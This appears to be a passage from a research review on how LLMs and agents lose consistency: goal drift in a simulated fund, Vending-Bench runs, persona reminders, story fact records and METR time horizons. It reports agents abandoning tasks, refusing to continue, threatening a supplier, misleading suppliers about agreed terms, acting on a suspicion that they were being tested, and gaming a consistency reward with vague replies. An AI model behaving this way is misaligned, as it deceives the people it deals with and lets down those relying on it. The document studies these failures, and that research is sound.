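A poor plan did more harm than no plan. Leaving out the instruction to reproduce the bug lowered success for all four models, even though Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway. Leaving out validation hurt GPT-5 mini badly, because it relied on that phase to catch wrong patches. DeepSeek-R1's collapse is weaker evidence about planning. In 349 runs without the reproduction phase, it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format until the run ended, but it did the same in 413 runs where the only change was an extra instruction to summarize its work.

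Adding good advice to the plan could also make results worse. When the plan told agents to run the existing tests first, DeepSeek-V3 fixed fewer bugs, probably because the long test output led it to start setting up the test environment. When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small mostly reproduced the bug first anyway, which was arguably a better way to work.

### When the goal drifts

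An agent can revise its steps many times and still work towards the same goal. A change in the goal itself is more serious. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a change with a simulated investment fund called Apex Capital. The system prompt told the agent either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two.

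Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news and emails that favoured the other goal. A pension trustee might complain that the fund's environmental policy was costing retirees money. None of the messages told the agent to change its goal. To measure drift, the researchers took the share of the budget that went into stocks fitting the assigned goal, and compared it with the share in a run without pressure:

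$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}} - \phi_{\text{test}})$$

If an agent invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift is 0.2.

All four models drifted when the prompt merely stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those with the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted more than the smaller ones when their goal was profit. A firmer prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

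In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its polluting stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of profit-seeking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift even after 64. Models failed to sell old polluting stocks more often than they bought new ones. This kind of drift is easy to overlook because the agent takes no action that looks wrong.

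To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with one repeated token, keeping the text equally long. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not enough to explain it. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift scores rose with the number of random replies. This resembles the self-conditioning in the running-sum experiment. But an agent that copies nonsense makes no trades and automatically gets a high drift score, so the experiment shows that models copied their history but does not show that they adopted a new goal. The researchers call the evidence suggestive.

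### Drift from another agent's history

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. With a firm prompt, these models almost perfectly resisted 30 quarters of pressure to give up the profit goal. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, did not.

The newer models then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had been managing. The system prompt still gave the original goal, but the context now contained 30 quarters of GPT-4o mini's drift away from it. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued in the wrong direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with reasoning usually named the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered reliably.

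In a longer version with a planned change of goal, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. This could be drift, or a cautious reading of the instructions. Menon and colleagues had found that GPT-5 mini recovered much better when they told it explicitly in the prompt that the whole budget included stocks the fund already held.

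Models can also carry over a goal from their own earlier work. In another experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to emissions after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept seeking profit. With reasoning, Sonnet mostly switched to the new goal. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

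The results don't support a link between generally putting the system prompt above a user's message and resisting inherited drift. When a user openly contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B kept to the system prompt more often than any model except the two GPT-5 versions, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

The effect also depends on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent ranks emergency room patients and has to put insured patients first, while staff send messages urging it to put the sickest first. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, most models returned to the assigned rule, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and there are no old holdings to sell. The fund experiment also used a single GPT-4o mini run as the history for its pressure test, so it gives little idea of how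 often inherited drift would occur in practice. Still, inherited drift is a realistic worry whenever one agent takes over another's work, because a model that passes a test with a clean history may behave differently with a messy one.

### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested a longer job with no hostile messages. An agent starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find suppliers by email, order products, stock the machine, set prices and collect the money. Each of these tasks is easy. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but can save notes.

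Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, ending with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, ended with $844. But Sonnet's worst run ended with $476 and no sales, and the other models' results also varied greatly between runs.

The failures usually started with a small misunderstanding about a delivery. On the morning of the expected delivery date given in a supplier's email, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and tried to stock the machine. The attempt failed because the goods arrived later that day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents often did something else instead.

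In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent concluded that the business was failing and declared it closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime. It answered every later prompt to continue by saying that the business no longer existed. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent threats whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent began describing its actions instead of calling its tools, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Agents rarely recovered. Hundreds of messages after giving up, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent noticed the date on an email, realized that the goods had arrived, and started selling again.

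These agents had abandoned the task but stayed consistent with their own mistaken premise. If the business had closed, as Sonnet had written, the fee would look like theft. The same problem occurs when a model carries a wrong total forward, except that here each new step made the error harder to undo.

A full context doesn't seem to be the cause. On average, Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its 30,000-token context filled up, while Haiku's stopped 24 days before. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. What the context contained may matter more than how full it was. After a long series of emergency emails, the latest 30,000 tokens would hold little except the emergency, though Backlund and Petersson didn't test this.

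### Results on the successor

*Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' successor to its original benchmark, runs for a simulated year and scores agents by their final bank balance. Its additions include dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 from a start of $500, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, a figure based on calculation rather than human play.

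Earnings measure consistency less directly in this version, because a model can stay on task all year and still negotiate badly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 earned $9,235, less than the older Opus 5. The same post describes Opus 5.5 misleading suppliers about terms they had already agreed on, so a contradiction in an agent's emails may be a tactic rather than a lapse.

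Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026 on a benchmark in which models run a vending machine for a year. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), it suspected throughout the year that it was in a test, and even recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It consistently treated supplier bankruptcies and customer complaints as traps and placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, which apparently cost it money.

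*AutoVend* (2026) had five agents manage a network of vending machines with a shared warehouse, where every restocking visit costs money. Four of the five did worse than a simple program that followed fixed inventory rules. The program may have done better because it applied the same rules throughout, but the rules themselves may also have been better.

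## What reduces inconsistency

A remedy can change the text in a model's context, keep a record outside that text, or change the model through training. Anyone who writes prompts can change the context. Keeping a record requires extra software, and training requires access to the model's parameters, which users of most leading models don't have.

### Reminders during a conversation

The simplest way to counter a fading persona is to restate it. Leins and colleagues measured how much this helps in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with high or moderate ADHD who were telling a friend about their school day. After every four messages, the same four models rated the latest part of the conversation for signs of ADHD, without seeing the persona.

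Some conversations repeated the full persona description. Others included a two-sentence instruction to remember the persona and let it show. In a third group, a separate monitor model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a short instruction about whatever behaviour had slipped, such as restlessness. The software showed each message to the student model for one reply and then deleted it.

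The full persona and the short reminder came either on a fixed schedule (after messages 8, 16 and 24) or whenever the rating had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. The instructions about specific behaviour came only when the rating had moved that far.

| Intervention | Timing | Rating at message 4 | Rating at message 28 | Cut in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
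| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | After drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific behaviour | After drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

Every intervention slowed the drift, but none stopped it. The last column makes the interventions look more effective than the ratings themselves do, because it gives the modelled rate of decline after message 8, when the interventions could begin to work, and leaves out the steep fall before that. Over the whole conversation, the ratings fell by 7.7 points with the specific instructions and 19.9 points with no intervention, so the fall was about 61% smaller with the instructions.

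Waiting for drift before inserting the fixed texts had no clear advantage over inserting them on a schedule. It also used more of them, four or five in a typical conversation compared with three. Leins and colleagues point out that this kind of trigger can act only after the character has slipped.

The benefit of a reminder also wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, ratings fell by about 5 points over stretches without a reminder and stayed almost level over stretches with one. Part of that difference is due to the steep early fall. Sending five reminders instead of three helped only slightly.

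These results fit the idea that a persona fades when nothing recent in the transcript prompts it. A reminder puts a cue next to the message the model is answering, much as the short inserted exchange did for the assistant's default character. It doesn't change the rest of the transcript, including replies in which the persona had already faded. It also can't restore a fact missing from the persona description, such as the age a model gave Nora in chapter one.

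### The 87% result

The specific instructions did best by a wide margin, but Leins and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. The monitor read the model's scores on 18 questionnaire items and told it which behaviours to show more or less of, and the judges then rated the model on the same 18 items. A student who mentions fidgeting because the monitor has just asked for it will score higher on fidgeting, even if the portrayal hasn't otherwise improved.

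The study did not test these instructions on a fixed schedule, so it can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their timing. The monitor had also read the latest messages, which may have helped as much as the ratings did. The monitor's target was the model's own score at message 4, so if the model had started by overacting, the instructions would have kept it overacting. No human raters checked the result.

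The result is still plausible, because a persona description can remain in the context without making clear what it requires in a conversation about homework, and the monitor supplied that information. Without a monitor, repeating the whole persona on a schedule is reasonable, although its advantage over the short reminder was modest and uncertain.

### Does drift settle at a level?

If drift grew without limit, reminders would only postpone the loss of the persona. Dongre and colleagues argue that it settles instead. They describe the divergence $D_t$ between a tested model and a reference model with a recurrence, a formula that gives each turn's value from the one before:

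$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the systematic change, which depends on how far the model has already diverged, $\eta_t$ is random variation, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate the systematic part, the researchers fit a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink and a small one tends to grow. The expected change is zero when $a + bD^* = 0$, so the equilibrium is

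$$D^* = -\frac{a}{b}$$

For LLaMA-3.1-8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, which gives an equilibrium divergence of 20.4. A reminder at every turn would lower $a$ by $\delta$, which would also lower the equilibrium. A single reminder would lower the divergence only temporarily.

In one of the study's tasks, the model repeatedly rewrote a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. In another, it played a shop or airline customer. Reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7 cut the average divergence by 6% to 12%. A judge model's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4. The estimated equilibrium fell to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

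The negative slope is weaker evidence of a force pulling the model back than it seems. Subtracting the equilibrium from both sides gives

$$D_{t+1} - D^* = (1+b)(D_t - D^*) + \text{noise}$$

If $b$ were −0.5, half of any gap would remain after one turn. If $b$ is −1, none of it remains and the next value doesn't depend on the current one, as with random variation around a fixed average. Five of the study's six estimates of $b$ were between −0.96 and −1.43, close to what such variation would produce, but a slowly rising average with a lot of noise would give similar estimates. The sixth estimate was −2.44, at which each deviation would change sign and grow by 44% per turn, so the divergence would never settle. That estimate is probably unreliable because there were so few turns.

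The conversations lasted only 8 to 10 turns, which is enough to rule out explosive growth but not slow growth. Using GPT-4.1 as the reference could also hide drift, because it read the same conversation as the tested model, with the original goal added. If a chatty user made both models equally informal, the divergence between them would stay the same even though both broke the instruction.

In longer conversations, the evidence that drift slows is clearer than the evidence that it reaches an equilibrium. The ADHD personas without reminders faded quickly at first and then more slowly, but they were still fading at message 28. Leins and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a customer's task keeps bringing the goal back into the conversation, while a friend's questions may not. Even if drift did reach an equilibrium, a model writing a novel could still add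 contradictions at a steady rate.

### Changing who said what

Luo and Laban tested new speaker labels, which, unlike a reminder, leave the words of the conversation unchanged. With ordinary labels, human checkers found a model taking over its partner's role in 9% to 82% of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the new labels, they found no such cases, though a judge model still reported them in 3% to 24% of conversations.

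This remedy targets one cause, confusion about whose lines to continue. The personas became only a little steadier. Drift fell by 0.006 to 0.042 on the study's scale, where 0 means no change in the character's answers, and the smallest of these differences could easily be due to chance. Written-out thinking also changes what is in the context, and in the running-sum experiment it stopped models from copying their earlier mistakes.

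### Outlines, records and searches

Long stories need a different kind of help because they often contradict a detail from many pages earlier. One approach is to give the model an outline of all the chapters before it writes each one. The outline can fix the order of events and who dies when, but it can't include details the model invents while writing. If the model invents a scar for Nora in chapter three, the outline won't help keep that detail consistent in chapter ten.

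A running summary can record details such as a character's scar. The model rewrites the summary after each chapter and starts the next chapter from the new version. Wan and Chen note that the model may cut a seemingly minor detail that matters in a later chapter, and that exact facts can change unnoticed from one version to the next.

A fact record stores facts as separate entries, so the software can add, replace or delete one without changing the others. Designs differ in what an entry contains. *Narrative World Model* (2026) attaches a period of validity to each fact, so the record can list Nora as living in Lyon until chapter five and in Paris afterwards without a conflict. It also retrieves material only from chapters up to the current one, which keeps later twists out of earlier scenes. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) stores facts about the world separately from each character's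 beliefs. If Nora has secretly found her key, the record can include that fact along with her brother's belief that the key is still lost.

Retrieval searches the earlier text itself, so the exact wording is still available, but the search has to find it. A search that ranks sentences by shared words may miss Nora's age if chapter one says only that she was born the year the mill closed.

All of these can pass errors on. When an entry is missing, the model has to search for the fact or make it up. A wrong entry may do more damage, because later chapters will follow it. If the record gives Nora's age as 39 after chapter four, every later chapter may repeat 39 and pass any check against the record, even though she was 45 when the book opened. A wrong total in the running-sum task spread the same way.

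### A system that tracks the story

Wan and Chen's own system, NstAgent, combines an outline, a fact record and retrieval. Before each chapter, the model receives the original request, the full outline and the current record, but none of the earlier chapters. It can reread up to three of them and run up to five searches. It then writes the chapter, corrects any mistakes it notices, and updates the record once.

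The record has three parts:

- *Characters:* each one's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. A new entry replaces the old one completely.
- *Past events:* things that have happened, may matter later and aren't in the outline.
- *Future requirements:* promises the story has made, such as a clue that needs an explanation. The model deletes them once it has fulfilled them.

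At 100,000 words, the record typically held about a dozen characters, 120 to 160 past events and fewer than ten open promises.

The researchers compared NstAgent with a system that used the same outline but kept only a running summary. The table shows contradictions per 10,000 words, counted by the strict judge described earlier.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NstAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NstAgent |
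|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

At full length, the density was 39% lower for DeepSeek and 23% lower for Luna. In the shortest stories, the record made no real difference for Luna, presumably because a good summary can hold most of the important details. NstAgent cost about as much as the summary system, roughly $1.30 for a novel written with DeepSeek.

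To see which parts of the system mattered, Wan and Chen removed them one at a time and had DeepSeek write 20,000-word stories. The density rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the record and to 9.8 without the tools for rereading, searching and correcting. Without the record, DeepSeek looked things up far more often but lost track of the plot and left more threads unresolved. Without the tools, it made more mistakes about details and dates. That fits the design of the record, which isn't required to include a character's age or appearance. Luna used the system differently, almost never searching, but still benefited from it.

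Wan and Chen didn't test a model with all the earlier chapters in its context, although many current models could fit a 100,000-word novel. Their results show that a structured record is better than a summary, but not whether it is better than the full text. Even with the record, the judge reported about seven contradictions in roughly the last 10,000 words of each 100,000-word novel, though it tends to count the same contradiction several times.

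A model may also fail to use a fact that is in the record. The narrator that moved Captain Dallas off the bridge had the relevant fact in its prompt. One response is to check each passage before accepting it, as the executors that enforce an agent's plan check each step. *ConWriter* lists what must be true before and after each scene and what must not happen in it, compares the draft with the list, and rewrites only the offending sentences. Once a scene passes, it enters the record. The check can't detect a mistake that is already in the record, and it might lead *ConWriter* to change a correct scene to match the mistake.

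*ConWriter* reports large gains from small samples. With 20 stories per condition and a requested length of 3,000 words, its system reduced error density by 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 79% for Qwen3.5-Plus. But the published densities imply that Qwen made exactly one detected error with the system and one without it. Qwen's error density fell because the faulty story was about 14,000 words long with the system and about 3,000 without it. DeepSeek's improvement is more convincing, because the system reduced several errors to one.

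### Training for a steady character

Prompts and records don't change the model's habits. If training has given a model a strong tendency to act like a cheerful assistant, more training is a more direct remedy. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) was partly a response to simulated therapy patients who recovered from depression after a few kind words.

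They trained Llama-3.1-8B to play a patient, a student with a particular learning style, and a partner in casual conversation. The model first learned to imitate a collection of simulated dialogues. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model produced replies and training made the rewarded ones more likely. A judge model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared each reply $r_t$ with the persona $P$ and gave it 1 if the two were consistent and 0 if they weren't. The score for a conversation of $T$ replies is the average:

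$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

| Role | Before training | Imitation only | Imitation and reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual partner | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Student | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Patient | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.90 |

Abdulhai and colleagues summarize this as a reduction in inconsistency of over 55%, but going by the scores, the share of inconsistent replies fell by between 72% and 97%. For the casual partner, imitation alone did almost as well as training with the reward. The reward mattered for the student and most of all for the patient, whom imitation had made less consistent. The trained patient's score still dropped from 0.95 in 10-line conversations to 0.88 in 60-line ones.

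The judge's verdicts were sometimes wrong, too. In one published example, it explained that all five of a student's lines fitted the persona but then marked three of them as contradictions, giving the student a score of 0.4. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to write lines that this judge marks correctly.

### Earning the reward by saying little

The judge scored each reply without the surrounding conversation, so it could not penalize repetition. A model could therefore get full marks by repeating one safe remark about its persona. It could also score well by staying vague, because a reply like "That's a great question, I'd love to hear more" contradicts almost no persona, whereas a specific detail such as a home town could be wrong.

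The published conversations from before the training show how this could happen. A model playing Anaís, a social work student who loves to cook, got a perfect score with five replies that were all about food bringing people together. A model playing Ethan, from Wisconsin, told a better story about rappelling down a cliff to rescue a hiker, but Ethan's persona had no such job and he scored 0.6. Abdulhai and colleagues also noticed that Llama's dialogue before the training was more varied than that of another model, Mistral, and scored lower for consistency.

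Their tests only partly address the problem. On a general test of following instructions, the trained model did about as well as the original, but that test doesn't involve playing a persona. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rate ten conversations per role after training. The patient got 35% for informativeness and 40% for adapting to the conversation, and the casual partner got 72% for both. One would expect low scores like the patient's from a model that plays safe, but the researchers report no such ratings for the untrained model, so it's unclear whether the training caused the low scores.

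Letting the judge read the whole conversation might help, because it could then penalize repetition. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tried this kind of training with a different reward, based on preferences between replies. The model still learned to exploit the scoring, for example by asking several questions in one reply. A more reliable test would measure repetition, concrete detail and consistency before and after training.

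The reward also doesn't cover facts that the persona leaves out. If Nora's description doesn't mention a sister, she can call her sister Anna on one page and Marie on another, and both lines will pass. Abdulhai and colleagues also measured whether a character's lines agree with each other, but they didn't train on that measure. They acknowledge that their method may punish changes that make sense. A patient who slowly improves because the therapy is working would lose points.

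## How consistency changes as models become more capable

A more capable model makes fewer errors per step, but people also give it longer tasks, so the share of tasks that go wrong can rise even as the model improves.

### Longer assignments

Suppose a model has a step accuracy of 0.99 and its users give it tasks of 50 steps. By the simple formula for error-free runs, it completes $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%, of them without an error. A new version raises step accuracy to 0.999, and the users start giving it tasks of 1,000 steps. It completes $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of these without an error.

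| Step accuracy | 50 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% | 37% |

On tasks of any fixed length, the new version is much better. It makes a tenth as many errors per step, but the tasks have grown twentyfold, so the average number of errors per task doubles from 0.5 to 1. Someone who went from asking for chapters to asking for whole novels would therefore see more failures than before. If they had lengthened their tasks only to 500 steps, the same share of tasks would fail as before.

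How often people see a model fail therefore depends partly on which tasks they give it. If they always choose the longest tasks it can complete half the time, it will fail half of them however capable it becomes, and each failure will waste more work as the tasks get longer.

### How long a task models can finish

The best-known measurements of task length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes an average of their successful times as the length of each task. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the curve has the form

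$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H_{50})^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls. The 50% time horizon, $H_{50}$, is the length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it should succeed four times in five. Both measure the difficulty of the work in human time. The agents themselves are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

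In August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The older o3 had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives 50% horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. In January 2026, Cotra had expected the best model to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

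By then the estimates had become very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model solved most of the tasks and few very long ones remained to distinguish it from a better model. That January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. Even 31 long tasks were soon too few, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

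The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any individual horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ from each other.

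The same proportional increase in task length is harder for models to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026) recalculated the time horizons of 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks hardly got harder for the models between about 2 and 30 minutes. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

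### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute's worth of human work. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by $H_{50}$:

$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/H_{50}}$$

This is the formula $p^t$ from the running-sum discussion with minutes in place of steps, and it makes a prediction that METR's figures can test. The 80% horizon should be

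$$H_{80} = H_{50} \cdot \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\, H_{50}$$

Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5 and 30 minutes for o3, but METR's figures were 25 and 20. Both models were less reliable on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and they should be more reliable on long ones. A METR-style curve through GPT-5's two published points gives it a 24% chance of completing a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under Ord's formula.

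METR runs each task six times, which allows a sharper test of whether the failure rate is constant. With a constant failure rate, GPT-5 would succeed on 63% of attempts at tasks that take people 90 minutes and 40% of attempts at tasks that take 3 hours. Across tasks in this range, it would succeed all six times on at most about 6% and fail all six times on at most 5%. GPT-5 actually succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks and failed every time on another third.

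So tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. This rules out a single failure rate for all tasks, though each task could still have its own constant rate. As with the interactive film stories, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall with length even if it is constant within every run. To find out whether it is constant within runs, researchers would have to record when each run went wrong, which a final score doesn't show.

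The choice of formula matters most for people who need high reliability. At 99% success, Ord's formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two minutes, while the curve through the two published points gives about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks.

### Finishing a task and staying consistent

A time horizon is based on how often a model reaches an acceptable result, and progress at finishing tasks doesn't guarantee progress at staying consistent. An agent could contradict its own plan three times, notice each time, and still submit a working program. A model could also finish a novel of the requested length in which Nora is 45 and later 39.

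Still, long horizons are some evidence of consistency. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share the work. A typical long task in its collection is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that kept forgetting its earlier attempts would have trouble finishing.

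But METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much long work lacks. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 very hard software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, a judgment based largely on one programming task and information from Anthropic.

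In November 2026, METR published its most recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that required judgment. The models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

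Results from real work are also less impressive than the horizons suggest. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Inconsistency is only one of many reasons a model can miss that standard.

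Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons on METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. Google's figure comes from the Gemini 4 Argon model card. At 80% success, the METR-scale horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted general benchmark scores to get the METR-scale horizons and did not use METR's own tests, so these ratios are weaker evidence against METR's measurements than they look. METR itself warns that its tasks are much tidier than paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result.

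The best evidence on the consistency of a leading model of late 2026 is still the simulated workday of Barres and colleagues. GPT-6.2 Astra solved many tasks in only some of its runs, so an employer who saw one successful run couldn't assume the next would succeed.

### When errors become too rare to look for

Failures could also become more noticeable because people stop checking. Suppose a model makes an error on 1% of its steps, and its user checks 95% of the steps and catches every error in them. Over 10,000 steps, the model makes 100 errors, and 5 of them reach a reader or a customer. The next model makes only 10 errors in 10,000 steps, but the user now trusts it and checks nothing, so all 10 get through, twice as many as before. To let no more than 5 through, the user would have to keep checking at least half of the steps.

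Psychologists who study automation call this complacency, and they have observed it in people who monitor mostly reliable equipment. How much it matters with language models is harder to tell, because the benchmarks for stories, personas and agents don't include a user who could stop checking. The ConStory-Bench test, in which novelists worked in a hurry, shows only that people can miss errors they are looking for.

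Fluent work from a capable model doesn't always convince people. METR's staff rejected every test that the models designed, and Epoch found the work of the strongest models below its standard. But those reviewers had been asked to judge the work, whereas a novelist on a deadline who has received ten clean chapters in a row from a model has less reason to read the eleventh closely.

Ten clean chapters justify that trust less when the model's errors are random. A mistake the model makes every time will show up in a single trial, but a model that fails at random in one run out of 20 has a 60% chance ($0.95^{10}$) of getting through ten trials without a failure. A model whose remaining errors are mostly random is therefore easy to overrate.

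### Repeated mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is random in this sense. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, so it reflects mistakes that recur. Variance is the spread of the individual answers around that average. Error-incoherence is the share that comes from variance, added up over all the questions $i$:

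$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{error}_i}$$

A score of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and a score of 1 means its failures have no systematic part.

Suppose one model's error consists of 30 units from bias and 10 from variance, and its successor's consists of 4 and 6. Error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 25% to 60%. But total error falls from 40 units to 10, and variance falls too, so the successor makes fewer mistakes and its answers vary less. It scores as more incoherent only because bias fell by a larger proportion than variance.

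The programming tasks in the study show how this happens. Hägele and colleagues recorded which of a project's automatic tests each attempt passed, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If an agent passes a particular test in a share $p$ of its runs, its average is $p$ and the target is 1. Then

$$\text{bias}^2 = (1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p$$

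On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so an agent that improves on a hard test always becomes more incoherent on it. An agent that passes 3 of 30 runs scores 10%, and one that passes 27 scores 90%. Over many tests, the score also depends on how the failures are spread across them. With two tests, an agent that always passes one and always fails the other scores 0, while an agent that passes each of them half the time scores 50%, although both pass half the tests on average.

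The measure compares separate runs, so it doesn't measure whether a single run is consistent with itself. A model that contradicts itself in the same way in every run gets a perfect score, as it does under the consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues. The measure also needs a target, and an open request for a story has none. To apply it to a novel, Hägele and colleagues would first have had to decide what Nora's age should be.

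### Longer reasoning and larger models

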